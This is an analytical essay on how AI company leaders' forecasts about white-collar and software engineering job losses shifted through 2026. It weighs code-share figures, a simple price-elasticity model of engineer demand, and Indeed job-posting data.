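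Three months later, on 5 May, Amodei spoke alongside JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon at an Anthropic event for the financial industry. He said that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described this as a shift from jobs disappearing to jobs "transforming and multiplying". However, Amodei immediately warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption".

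The reassuring part echoed Amodei's March 2025 argument about comparative advantage. At the May event, he said companies could choose between doing the same work with fewer resources and doing more with the same resources, a distinction he had also made in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). That essay also repeated the forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). So in May, Amodei changed which part of his view he emphasised.

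Amodei continued to issue warnings. In July, the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported him as saying that coding would go first and software engineering after it. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 25 November 2026) reported another warning about entry-level white-collar jobs. The five-year deadline for his original warning falls in 2030. If each new warning starts another five-year period, the forecast becomes much harder to check. In early December, he said employment risks might limit how fast US companies introduce AI, but he opposed a unilateral pause by the US industry (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*).

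### Other voices in 2026

At the same Davos session, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he expected AI to disrupt some jobs in the next five years or so and create new, perhaps more meaningful ones. He thought the first effects on junior jobs and internships might come in 2026. He called the period after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human thinking in all areas) "uncharted territory". His near-term view is close to Pichai's in 2025.

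Anthropic staff made some of the bleakest statements. In February, the creator of Claude Code suggested that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). This is a weaker claim than the one in the headline, which was about engineers going extinct, because engineers could keep working under another title. In May, the day before Altman's interview in Australia, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale" (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He was talking about workers in general and did not say how likely this was.

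Outside the frontier AI companies, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In June, he said he had always meant tasks, not jobs (telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman clarifies months after warning*). Rogelberg also cited Nvidia's Jensen Huang's view that AI would not affect the number of jobs. This is compatible with Huang's 2024 career advice to young people if he expected work to move between occupations.

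### Three explanations and what each predicts

Leaders could have softened their message because the evidence changed, because their incentives changed, or because they were correcting reports of what they had said. These explanations can overlap, but each implies something different about when leaders would speak and what they would say.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected wording |
|---|---|---|
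| The evidence changed | After new employment data, with leaders who see the same data moving in the same direction | They name the forecast that failed and point to the data |
| Incentives changed | Before a share offering or a large sale, or as public hostility grows | They reassure the audience that matters most and withdraw little |
| Earlier forecasts were misreported | After inaccurate or critical coverage, whatever is happening to employment | The "new" position matches the original transcript |

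### Did the evidence change their minds?

Altman's wording in May fits this explanation well. He named a forecast, said it had failed, and cited what had "actually happened" as the reason. The evidence at the time broadly supported him. Rogelberg cited the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no significant changes since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or how long people in highly AI-exposed jobs stayed unemployed. Job advertisements for software engineers had also begun to recover.

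The timing fits less well, because in January Beddoes had already told the Davos audience that economists could find no discernible effect of AI on the labour market. Still, a forecast of rapid job losses becomes less plausible with each month that they don't appear, so Altman may have changed his mind gradually. But his main example in the May interview was his own inbox, and he cited no jobs figures, according to The Star.

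Amodei had access to much the same evidence and kept warning. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Amodei's warnings may still be reasonable, because he said at Davos that he had never claimed AI was already affecting employment in 2025, and that he expected its effects to compound.

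How much a first year with few job losses counts against his forecast depends on whether the decline is steady or accelerating. Suppose half of entry-level jobs disappear over five years. If the losses are spread evenly, 10% of the original jobs go in the first year, which statisticians would probably notice. If the losses double every year, less than 2% go in the first year and about 26% in the fifth. Employment data from 2025 and early 2026 therefore count heavily against a steady decline but only slightly against an accelerating one, which would look much like no decline until late in the period.

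### Share offerings, customers and public hostility

The share-offering explanation is based on timing. When Altman spoke in May, OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a US share offering within weeks, according to The Star. It might have been aiming for a $1 trillion valuation. Rogelberg reported that Anthropic was preparing an offering too. A company selling shares to the public might well prefer not to be known for destroying jobs.

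One good reason to doubt that share offerings made AI leaders more reassuring is that Anthropic behaved differently in similar circumstances. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* contrasted Olah's Vatican speech with Altman's interview the following day. In September, Amodei argued that the AI industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). On 25 November, Puri reported that Amodei had renewed his warning about jobs. Anthropic's offering had taken place by 1 December, when Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reported that it had made hundreds of employees millionaires. If the offering had pushed Amodei towards reassurance, he should have been most reassuring during these months.

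Second, Altman has been optimistic about programmers since at least July 2025, and about work in general since 2024. An offering planned for 2026 might explain why he repeated these views more forcefully, but not where they came from.

Third, it isn't obvious which message investors prefer. A product that replaces expensive workers could be worth more than one that helps them. Smith notes that talk of replacing people may appeal to corporate customers and investors who hope to eliminate labour costs. Because an offering could explain either a softer or a harsher message, it is a weak explanation for both.

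Public hostility is a more convincing motive for Altman. In TIME's *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, pointed to polls showing that Americans felt quite negative about AI and said the industry had reversed its message in response. Altman had acknowledged growing public scepticism at an infrastructure conference in March (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Smith adds that AI companies facing possible regulation, or even nationalisation, have reason not to look like a threat to workers, and that Altman may have wanted to present OpenAI as friendlier than Anthropic. Altman's wording in May supports the last point, because he rejected the jobs apocalypse that "some of the companies in our space advocate or talk about", which sounds like a reference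 to Anthropic.

Incentives may also have shaped Amodei's message, though less obviously. Kahn argues that the warnings in Amodei's January essay suited Anthropic's reputation for safety, which had helped it win large business customers, but he did not think Amodei was insincere. Amodei gave his most reassuring remarks at an event for the financial industry, whose firms were potential customers. Lichtenberg suggested that Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon and its difficulties with regulators may have made optimism useful. Olah told his Vatican audience that commercial pressure, geopolitics, pride and ambition influence every frontier AI company, including his own. These influences are a good reason to check leaders' forecasts against other evidence, but they don't show which forecasts the leaders believe.

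### Were they correcting the record?

Suleyman's case fits the third explanation best. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying that AI would automate "most of those tasks", with lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff as his examples, but the outlet wrote in its headline that AI would replace every white-collar job. His clarification in June therefore matches what he said. It is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because he had said "fully automated", and an employer might not keep as many accountants once AI did most of their tasks.

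Amodei is also partly right that he was misunderstood. His 90% forecast did leave specification and design to programmers. More than a year later, journalists were still misreporting his other forecast, that AI could eliminate 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs. Rogelberg left out "entry-level", and Mousicos (*AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, 2026) wrote that he had predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs. These errors make his later statements look like a larger retreat than they were.

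But Amodei caused some of the confusion himself. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined his later claim that the 90% forecast had come "absolutely true" at Anthropic. He soon narrowed this to "many teams" without clearly correcting the original claim, so according to the post, it was reasonable for journalists to report the original. His clarification to Patel also left in place the most alarming interpretation of his forecast, that companies would eventually need 90% fewer engineers. He had not said this in March 2025, but he believed it in February 2026.

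Altman said his own intuitions had been "just off" and did not claim that anyone had misquoted him. But the press made his reversal look bigger than it was. In 2025, he had said on his brother's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away" but that people had always been good at finding new things to do (Rogelberg). By May 2026, he had become less worried about job losses, but he had believed all along that people would find new things to do.

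## Does AI writing most of the code mean fewer engineers?

Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of the code within three to six months, a period that ended in September 2025. That month, he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude" and complained that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The complaint is fair even if the forecast failed, because how the AI-written share of code affects the number of engineers depends only on how much of the job is coding and how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper.

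### Did the 90% forecast come true?

In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

That autumn, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked into the claim, partly through private conversations with Anthropic employees. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included scripts that engineers run once and discard.

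Both figures can be right. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines in a week, half of them written by AI, and also run 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts written entirely by AI. AI then wrote 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code (4,500 of 5,000 lines). Greenblatt argued that people usually mean something close to merged code when they ask how much an engineer has written. By that measure, the forecast had failed by its deadline even at Anthropic, where it had the best chance of coming true. Amodei's unqualified wording could also refer to professional software in general, where the forecast missed by much more.

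One missed forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster. Greenblatt interpreted Amodei as giving roughly a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and forecasts made with 65% confidence should fail about a third of the time. He was more troubled that Amodei had said the forecast had come true, since Anthropic benefits when people believe that AI is advancing quickly.

Greenblatt expected Anthropic to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast (December 2025 to June 2026). The company's later figures are roughly in line with this. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* put the share at 70–90% across teams, but this counted code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could include code that an engineer partly wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, used a stricter measure,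 the share of merged code that Claude had authored. That share was more than 80% as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's headline put the figure at over 90%, but Anthropic's "more than 80%" leaves it unclear whether the company had reached 90% by then, fourteen months after the forecast.

Amodei had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026. That was true of some individuals at Anthropic but does not appear to have been true of the company as a whole. One engineer there had not written a line of code in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

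In January, Fortune (2026) judged that the forecast had been "largely true" of Anthropic. But it gave the forecast as "up to 90%" in six to nine months, a weaker claim with a later deadline than Amodei's. Amodei was more careful in February, when he told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that what he forecast had "happened, at least at some places".

### How much code does AI write at other companies?

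Google has published the longest series of figures on AI-written code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, they cover new code that AI generates and engineers review, so they exclude older code already in Google's products. Google has not said whether it counts lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes. Microsoft's figure is an estimate that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave in 2025, as MobileSyrup reported. A figure for Snap, the maker of Snapchat, comes from TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

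Evidence about the wider industry comes from surveys. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* drew on estimates by developers at more than 500 organisations of how much of their own merged code AI had written. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) described a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, of 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers.

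| Period | Whose code | AI's share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | 25% | New code | The Decoder |
| 2025 | Microsoft | 20–30% | Code generated by AI | MobileSyrup |
| 2025 | Sonar's respondents | 42% | Committed code that AI generated or significantly assisted | EconoTimes |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code | The Decoder |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | Merged lines, outside estimate | Redwood Research |
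| January–March 2026 | DX's respondents | About 30% | Merged code, developers' estimates | DX |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | Snap | At least 65% | New code | TechSpot |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Merged code | Anthropic |

The rows measure different things, so a ten-point difference between two of them may mean nothing. The gap between DX's 30% and the 75–80% at Google and Anthropic is too large to dismiss as a difference in measurement, even though developers' estimates are rough. AI companies have their own models, staff who are keen to use them and a commercial reason to show them off. Other companies adopt more slowly. Amodei told Patel that large enterprises adopt coding agents many months after start-ups do, because they first have to complete legal and security reviews and explain the purchase to managers further down.

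Some companies publish targets, which can be mistaken for results. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said he expected AI to write 95% of code by 2030. TechSpot reported that some Meta teams aimed for 65% of their engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit in the first half of 2026. If every engineer commits the same amount, meeting that target guarantees only that AI was used for about 49% of the teams' code (65% of 75%). Targets can also inflate AI's share, because engineers who have to show that they use AI may ask for code nobody needs. Greenblatt noted that easily produced, low-value code raises AI's share much faster than it raises useful output.

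By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google DeepMind released with its new model. The report also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Both figures on code can be true because the first measures how much of the code AI writes, while the second measures how many changes involve a human. If an engineer describes a change, rejects the agent's first plan and approves its second, AI may write all 200 lines, but the change still counts toward the 88%. The second figure is more informative about employment because it shows how often the work still takes some of an engineer's time, though it doesn't show whether that is two minutes or two days.

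### From the share of code to the number of engineers

If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI removes 90% of that, the engineer's total work falls by 27%. A project then takes 73% as long, so output per engineer rises to 1/0.73, or about 1.37 times its old level. The share of time spent coding limits the gain, which is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Whether companies then need fewer engineers depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call the elasticity e and the productivity factor A (here 1.37). Suppose that engineers' pay is the only cost of making software, that pay per engineer stays the same, and that companies pass all their savings on to customers. Then:

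1. The price of software falls to 1/A of its old level, or 73%.
2. Customers buy A^e times as much software.
3. Each engineer makes A times as much as before, so companies need A^e ÷ A, or A^(e − 1), times as many engineers.

| Price elasticity (e) | Software bought, compared with before | Engineers employed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
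| 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.17 |

AI writes the same share of code in every row, but a company that starts with 100 engineers ends up with 73 if customers don't buy more at the lower price, and with 117 if they buy much more.

The share of time engineers spend coding affects how much their number changes, but not whether it rises or falls. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (June 2026), cites a 2019 review that found estimates of this share ranging from 9% to 61%. If AI removes 90% of coding time and the elasticity is 0.5, the number of engineers falls by 4% if the share is 9% and by 33% if it is 61%.

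### What the calculation leaves out

Several omissions make the result too favourable to engineers. If companies keep the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall, customers have no reason to buy more, and companies need 27% fewer engineers whatever the elasticity. The calculation also leaves out other costs, such as computing, marketing and the AI itself. If engineers' pay is half the price of software and the other costs don't change, the price falls by only 13.5%. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment would then fall by about 9% instead of rising by 17%, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to keep employment steady.

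Other omitted factors increase the need for engineers. Demand for software can grow for reasons unrelated to price, for example because carmakers put more software in each car or companies want new products built around AI. This growth adds engineers regardless of how strongly demand responds to price.

The calculation also leaves out timing. A company can cut staff this quarter, while the products that would create new jobs for them may take years to appear. It treats all engineers as interchangeable and assumes they will make all the extra software, though accountants or lawyers may build some of it for themselves. Finally, it uses one elasticity for all price changes, but a business that buys much more software when the price halves may already have all it wants by the time the price has fallen by 99%.

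### How much has output per engineer risen?

Estimates of how much AI raises engineers' productivity vary enormously with the measure, even within Anthropic. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company acknowledged that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. By January, pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer per day had risen by 67% as the company adopted Claude Code. In February, Amodei told Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20%" total speed-up, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier.

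Amodei's estimate is the most useful of these for employment because it measures overall progress, not the amount of code. It is a guess, but he has every reason to give a high number, so a modest one is more credible. He estimated that Anthropic was moving at most 20% faster, even though Claude was helping to write 70–90% of its code. With A at 1.2, employment in the simple calculation would fall by 9% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 10% at 1.5. Patel doubted even that gain, citing a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the benefit within Anthropic was unambiguous, and that a company under so much commercial pressure had no time to fool itself.

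A larger study supports the idea that an increase in code written leads to a smaller increase in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined successive generations of AI coding tools. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it covered 100,000 GitHub developers and found that coding agents led to an eightfold increase in lines written but only 30% more releases (finished versions that developers make available to users).

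Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how readily one can replace the other, at 0.25. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, companies would use only about 2.5% more of it relative to human effort. Suppose a release depends equally on AI and human effort, with this elasticity. Eight times as much AI effort would raise output by about 26%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it barely any further, because people would still have to do their part. However, the estimate describes the tools developers used at the time, and better agents could make substitution easier.

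### Is there vast unmet demand for software?

In the simple calculation, companies employ more engineers only if customers spend more on software in total, because all the money goes on engineers' pay. Altman's claim in July 2025 that the world wants a hundred times more software is about quantity. He attached no price to it, and the price decides what it means for jobs:

- If people buy 100 times as much software at a tenth of the price, they spend ten times as much, and companies need ten times as many engineers.
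- If they buy 100 times as much at a hundredth of the price, spending and employment stay the same.
- If they buy 100 times as much at a thousandth of the price, companies need only a tenth as many engineers.

These cases correspond to elasticities of 2, 1 and about 0.67. In the same talk, Altman imagined a millionfold fall in price, which would imply an elasticity of 0.5 if purchases rose a thousandfold. Huge demand for software therefore isn't enough to protect engineers' jobs.

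Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case for strong demand. They say demand for software rises sharply when its price falls. They point out that programmer employment in the United States grew from near zero around 1950 to millions, even as languages and tools kept making programmers more productive. The amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on roughly a hundred million lines of code. They contrast software with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so many calories.

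Amodei draws the opposite lesson from the comparison with farming. He told Patel that his January essay had used it to explain how automation moves from part of a job to nearly all of it. The disagreement is largely about whether demand for software will eventually reach a limit, as demand for food did.

The historical record favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but it doesn't establish an elasticity above 1. Computers also became much cheaper over the same period, and the internet and smartphones created uses for software that lower prices alone could not have created in 1980. Some of the growth would have happened even if programming had not become faster. Isolating the effect of price would require a case where software became cheaper to write and little else changed.

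AI coding tools come closer to such a case, and the early results are discouraging for the optimists. Across four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage, which suggests that developers can produce more software without customers wanting to use more of it. In February 2026, Patel likewise asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was if people were starting so many projects with AI. The marketplace data are limited, because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones and a hospital's new scheduling system would not appear in an app store.

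### If AI does 90% of the job, does the other 10% expand?

In May 2026, Amodei argued that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. A company might have ten engineers who each spend one day in ten on design and the rest on work that AI can now do. If the company wants ten times as much software, all ten can design full-time, as Amodei described. But if it wants only as much as before, one engineer can do all the design and the other nine have nothing to do. Amodei is right about how the job changes for engineers who stay, but how many stay depends on the demand for software.

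Amodei seemed aware of this. Fortune (2026) described him as open to Jevons' paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. The paradox requires an elasticity greater than 1. But Amodei's warning about AI's speed suggests that demand may not adjust in time. Fortune added that extra demand does not necessarily create work for the people who lost it. Cheaper legal services might enrich a law firm's partners and leave no work for the first-year associates who used to review its documents.

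In February, Amodei described to Patel a spectrum that runs from AI writing 90% of the lines of code to a 90% fall in demand for software engineers. He called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", and the simple calculation supports this. The table below is based on the assumptions that writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and that any given share of the lines or tasks used to take the same share of the time spent on them.

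| Milestone | Output per engineer, compared with before | Engineers if e = 0.5 | Engineers if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of lines | 1.37 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| AI writes 100% of lines | 1.43 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| AI does 90% of engineers' tasks | 10 | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| AI does 100% of today's tasks | No fixed limit | Depends on new tasks | Depends on new tasks |

Amodei told Patel that going from AI writing 90% of lines to 100% makes "a big difference in productivity". On these assumptions, that change raises output per engineer by only about 4%. He could still be right if an engineer who no longer has to read or fix any code can hand whole projects to AI, but then AI has taken over review and debugging as well as writing.

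Output per engineer rises most when AI moves beyond code to the rest of the job. A tenfold rise assumes that the 10% of tasks AI can't do take up 10% of an engineer's week, which may be too low. If those tasks are the hard ones and take up 40% of the week, output per engineer rises by a factor of 2.5.

Whether demand for engineers falls by 90% depends on how much more software customers buy as it gets cheaper, as well as on what AI can do. If AI does 90% of the work, the number of engineers falls by 90% only if customers buy no extra software at a tenth of the old price, which seems unlikely. If AI does 99% of the work and the price falls to a hundredth, the number of engineers would fall by 90% even if customers bought ten times as much software (a price elasticity of demand of 0.5). For Amodei's prediction of such a fall to come true, AI must take over almost the whole job and people must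 spend far less on engineers' work than they do now.

### Can AI take over deciding and delivering?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not get that far. They describe knowledge work as a sandwich with three layers. In software, the "decide" layer covers framing the problem, specifying and planning. The "execute" layer covers design and implementation, and the "deliver" layer covers testing, integration and maintenance. AI compresses the "execute" layer, and they argue that better models alone will not compress the other two.

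To decide what happens when a customer freezes a lost card, a bank must consider what customers expect, what regulators allow and how much it wants to spend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more of these decisions over time, but they argue that once every bank can hand a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any bank an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. They see no limit to this because software keeps getting more complex.

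Delivery is hard to automate for a different reason. Someone has to answer for failures, such as a frozen card that still works and lets a thief empty the account. Narayanan and Kapoor say today's AI is too unreliable for teams to release important code without testing and understanding it. Even if AI became reliable, society could use law, liability and professional norms to keep people accountable. Engineers can't take responsibility for a system they don't understand, so they need time to study the code, the business and the environment where the software runs.

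Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have their use of coding agents logged. Developers committed only 44% of the code that agents produced. They used agents most often to understand existing code (19% of requests), ahead of generating new code (13%). When they let the agent work with little supervision, a practice known as vibe coding, their commits introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of commits written entirely by humans. The participants were volunteers, so the numbers may not hold for companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

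Narayanan and Kapoor use the same distinction to argue that lawyers and accountants won't displace engineers by building their own software. Vibe coding is fine for a throwaway tool, but someone who can't judge the output can't safely use it for a payroll system. Enthusiasts for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL also promised that ordinary people would soon write their own programs. Narayanan and Kapoor say this never happened, because the hard part was judgment rather than syntax. But they concede that it "remains to be seen" whether today's engineers will be the ones who fill the new roles.

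The main reply is that coding agents are already taking on engineering work beyond writing code. Anthropic assesses Claude on several levels of engineering work, from coding tasks, through questions such as why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. *Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code* (AI Brief, 2026) reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's most open-ended engineering tasks and reviews code before engineers merge it. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, September 2026) reports a further step, though how much it matters depends on what "leads" means.

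Outside users are also giving AI more substantial work. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated each task's value by comparing it with freelance job postings, and found that the typical task's value rose by about 25% over those seven months. The Decoder reported that agents working with developers at Google completed a complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Migration involves a lot of testing and integration, which Narayanan and Kapoor place in the "deliver" layer.

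These examples show that AI can do some of the work in the outer layers, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tools, and some of it supports Narayanan and Kapoor. By June 2026, human review had become the constraint on Anthropic's output, according to The Next Web, as their account predicts for a company that has automated the middle. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about tasks where a computer can check the result, which include most coding, but that he had "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" about tasks that are hard to verify. A test suite can check whether the freeze button works but not whether the bank should have built it, so deciding may prove harder to automate than delivering.

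Part of the dispute is about who decides what to build. Patel suggested that an engineer's work includes writing long memos about a grand vision. Amodei replied that this was part of the company's job, not the engineer's, though he accepted that engineers write design documents. Narayanan and Kapoor count deciding what to build as a core part of engineering. If companies give that work to product managers, most engineering jobs could disappear even though people still make every important decision.

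Keeping people accountable also doesn't determine how many of them a company needs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison is apt, but one crane operator also moves loads that once took many labourers. In July, Fortune (2026) described a Narayanan slide in which the outer layers grow as the middle shrinks. If they grow because each product needs more thought and checking, engineers will keep their work even if customers buy no more software. But if they grow only because companies build more products, engineers' jobs again depend on demand.

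## Are employers advertising for and hiring fewer engineers?

Job advertisements and hires have moved in different directions, so optimists and pessimists can both cite real figures. US employers are advertising more software engineering jobs than in early 2025, but still fewer than before the pandemic. By one count, though, companies hired fewer than half as many software engineers in the year to April 2026 as in 2022.

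### The Indeed index since 2020

Indeed's index of US software development postings more than doubled from 100 on 1 February 2020 to a peak of 233.8 in 2022. It then fell by almost three-quarters to a low on 17 May 2025, slightly below its level in the worst week of the pandemic, according to Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*. Boot.dev sells programming courses, and its co-founder admits that a strong job market is good for his business, but the index figures he quotes are Indeed's.

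| Date | Software development postings (1 February 2020 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2022 peak | 233.8 |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 |
| 17 May 2025 (low) | 61.1 |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.4 |
| 27 February 2026 | 71.0 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 |
| October 2026 (average) | 79.4 |
| Mid-November 2026 (latest) | 81.6 |

The peak, the low and the two most recent values come from Boot.dev, and the rest come from FRED. Indeed occasionally revises the series, so a one-point difference between two rows may be due only to revisions. The recovery is much larger than that, with postings up about a third from the low, and more than a third of that rise came after June 2026.

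Software job postings rose and then fell unusually sharply. In February 2025, Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, compared Indeed's figures across industries in *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* Software was the only sector he looked at where postings had more than doubled by 2022, but they had since fallen to about 35% below their early 2020 level. Over the same five years, postings fell 19% in marketing, 8% in sales, and 7% in banking and finance, but rose 25% in construction and 10% overall. Orosz thought higher interest rates explained most of the fall in software.

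The gap between software and other jobs has since narrowed. The index for all US postings fell several points, to an average of 103.9 in October 2026, while the software index rose more than thirteen points.

### What changed after Claude Code's launch

According to Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, software development postings in mid-2026 were up almost 15% since Anthropic launched Claude Code on 24 February 2025, while postings overall were down 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, but that shortfall had shrunk to about 18% by mid-November.

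Indeed called the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", but warned that correlation does not imply causation. The dates match less closely than the comparison suggests. If postings in June 2026 were 15% above their level on launch day, the index must have been about 63 at launch. It then fell for almost three more months, to 61.1, before it started rising. Employers may have needed time to try coding agents and decide to hire more people to work with them. But the rise could equally have come from something else that happened in spring 2025, or from companies having cut back too far.

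The growth in software postings was also uneven. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the net increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%. These groups overlap, because a posting for a senior AI engineer counts in both.

Indeed concluded that demand was growing for experienced people who can work with AI, and not necessarily for software engineers in general. That is a reasonable interpretation, but how well senior roles' 71% share of the increase supports it depends on their share of software postings beforehand. If they already made up 70%, all levels would have grown at about the same rate. If they made up 40%, the increase would be heavily tilted towards experienced staff.

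AI terms have become common in job advertisements. Software development postings rose 14% in the year to April 2026, and more than 47% of them mentioned AI (Burleigh, 2026, *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing big growth in job demand*). An earlier Indeed Hiring Lab analysis found that at the end of 2025, technology postings that mentioned AI were about 45% above their February 2020 level, while technology postings overall were 34% below theirs.

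Some of the growth in AI job postings, and some of the decline in other engineering postings, must come from employers rewording advertisements for the same jobs. A bank that advertised for a Java developer in 2023 may advertise in 2026 for one who is "comfortable with AI coding tools". The bank has one vacancy in both years, but the job moves from the shrinking category to the growing one. Counting postings with AI in the job title is a stricter test than counting all those that mention AI, since fewer employers would rename a job because of a new tool.

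### Why the link with AI exposure reversed

Indeed also compared job postings across occupations by AI exposure. Postings tended to fall more in more exposed occupations between May 2022 and May 2026, but between May 2025 and May 2026 they tended to grow the most in those occupations. Indeed described the relationship as flipping "from job destruction to job creation".

Both results can come from the same history. Take two invented occupations:

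| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change over four years | Change over the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed to AI | 200 | 100 | 115 | −43% | +15% |
| Barely exposed | 120 | 106 | 100 | −17% | −6% |

The exposed occupation did worse over four years but better over one. This pattern can be explained without assuming that AI destroyed jobs until 2025 and created them afterwards. Hiring might have boomed while funding was cheap, collapsed when the funding ran out, and partly recovered because companies had cut more than they meant to.

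There are good reasons to take that possibility seriously. Indeed's comparison doesn't control for other differences between occupations, such as how sensitive they are to interest rates or how fast they grew during the pandemic. The four-year comparison starts at the peak of the labour market, which makes the occupations that boomed the most look the worst. The one-year comparison starts in May 2025, when software postings hit their low, so it shows software in the best possible light. Indeed also notes that postings in exposed occupations began to fall before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI could not have started the decline.

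The reversal is still evidence against the idea that AI is steadily replacing exposed workers, and replacing more of them as it improves. If that were happening, postings in exposed occupations should have fallen fastest in the year when coding agents spread, but they rose. This doesn't establish that AI raised demand, only that whatever raised postings that year outweighed any harm AI did to recruitment. Calling the rise "job creation" also goes further than the data, which count advertisements, not jobs.

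### Other countries

The rebound extends beyond the United States, but how far depends on the measure. Indeed found that software's share of all job postings was rising in most of the large developed economies it studied, but not in Germany or France. The trend was more consistent in English-speaking countries, and Indeed thought this might be because companies there adopted coding agents earlier.

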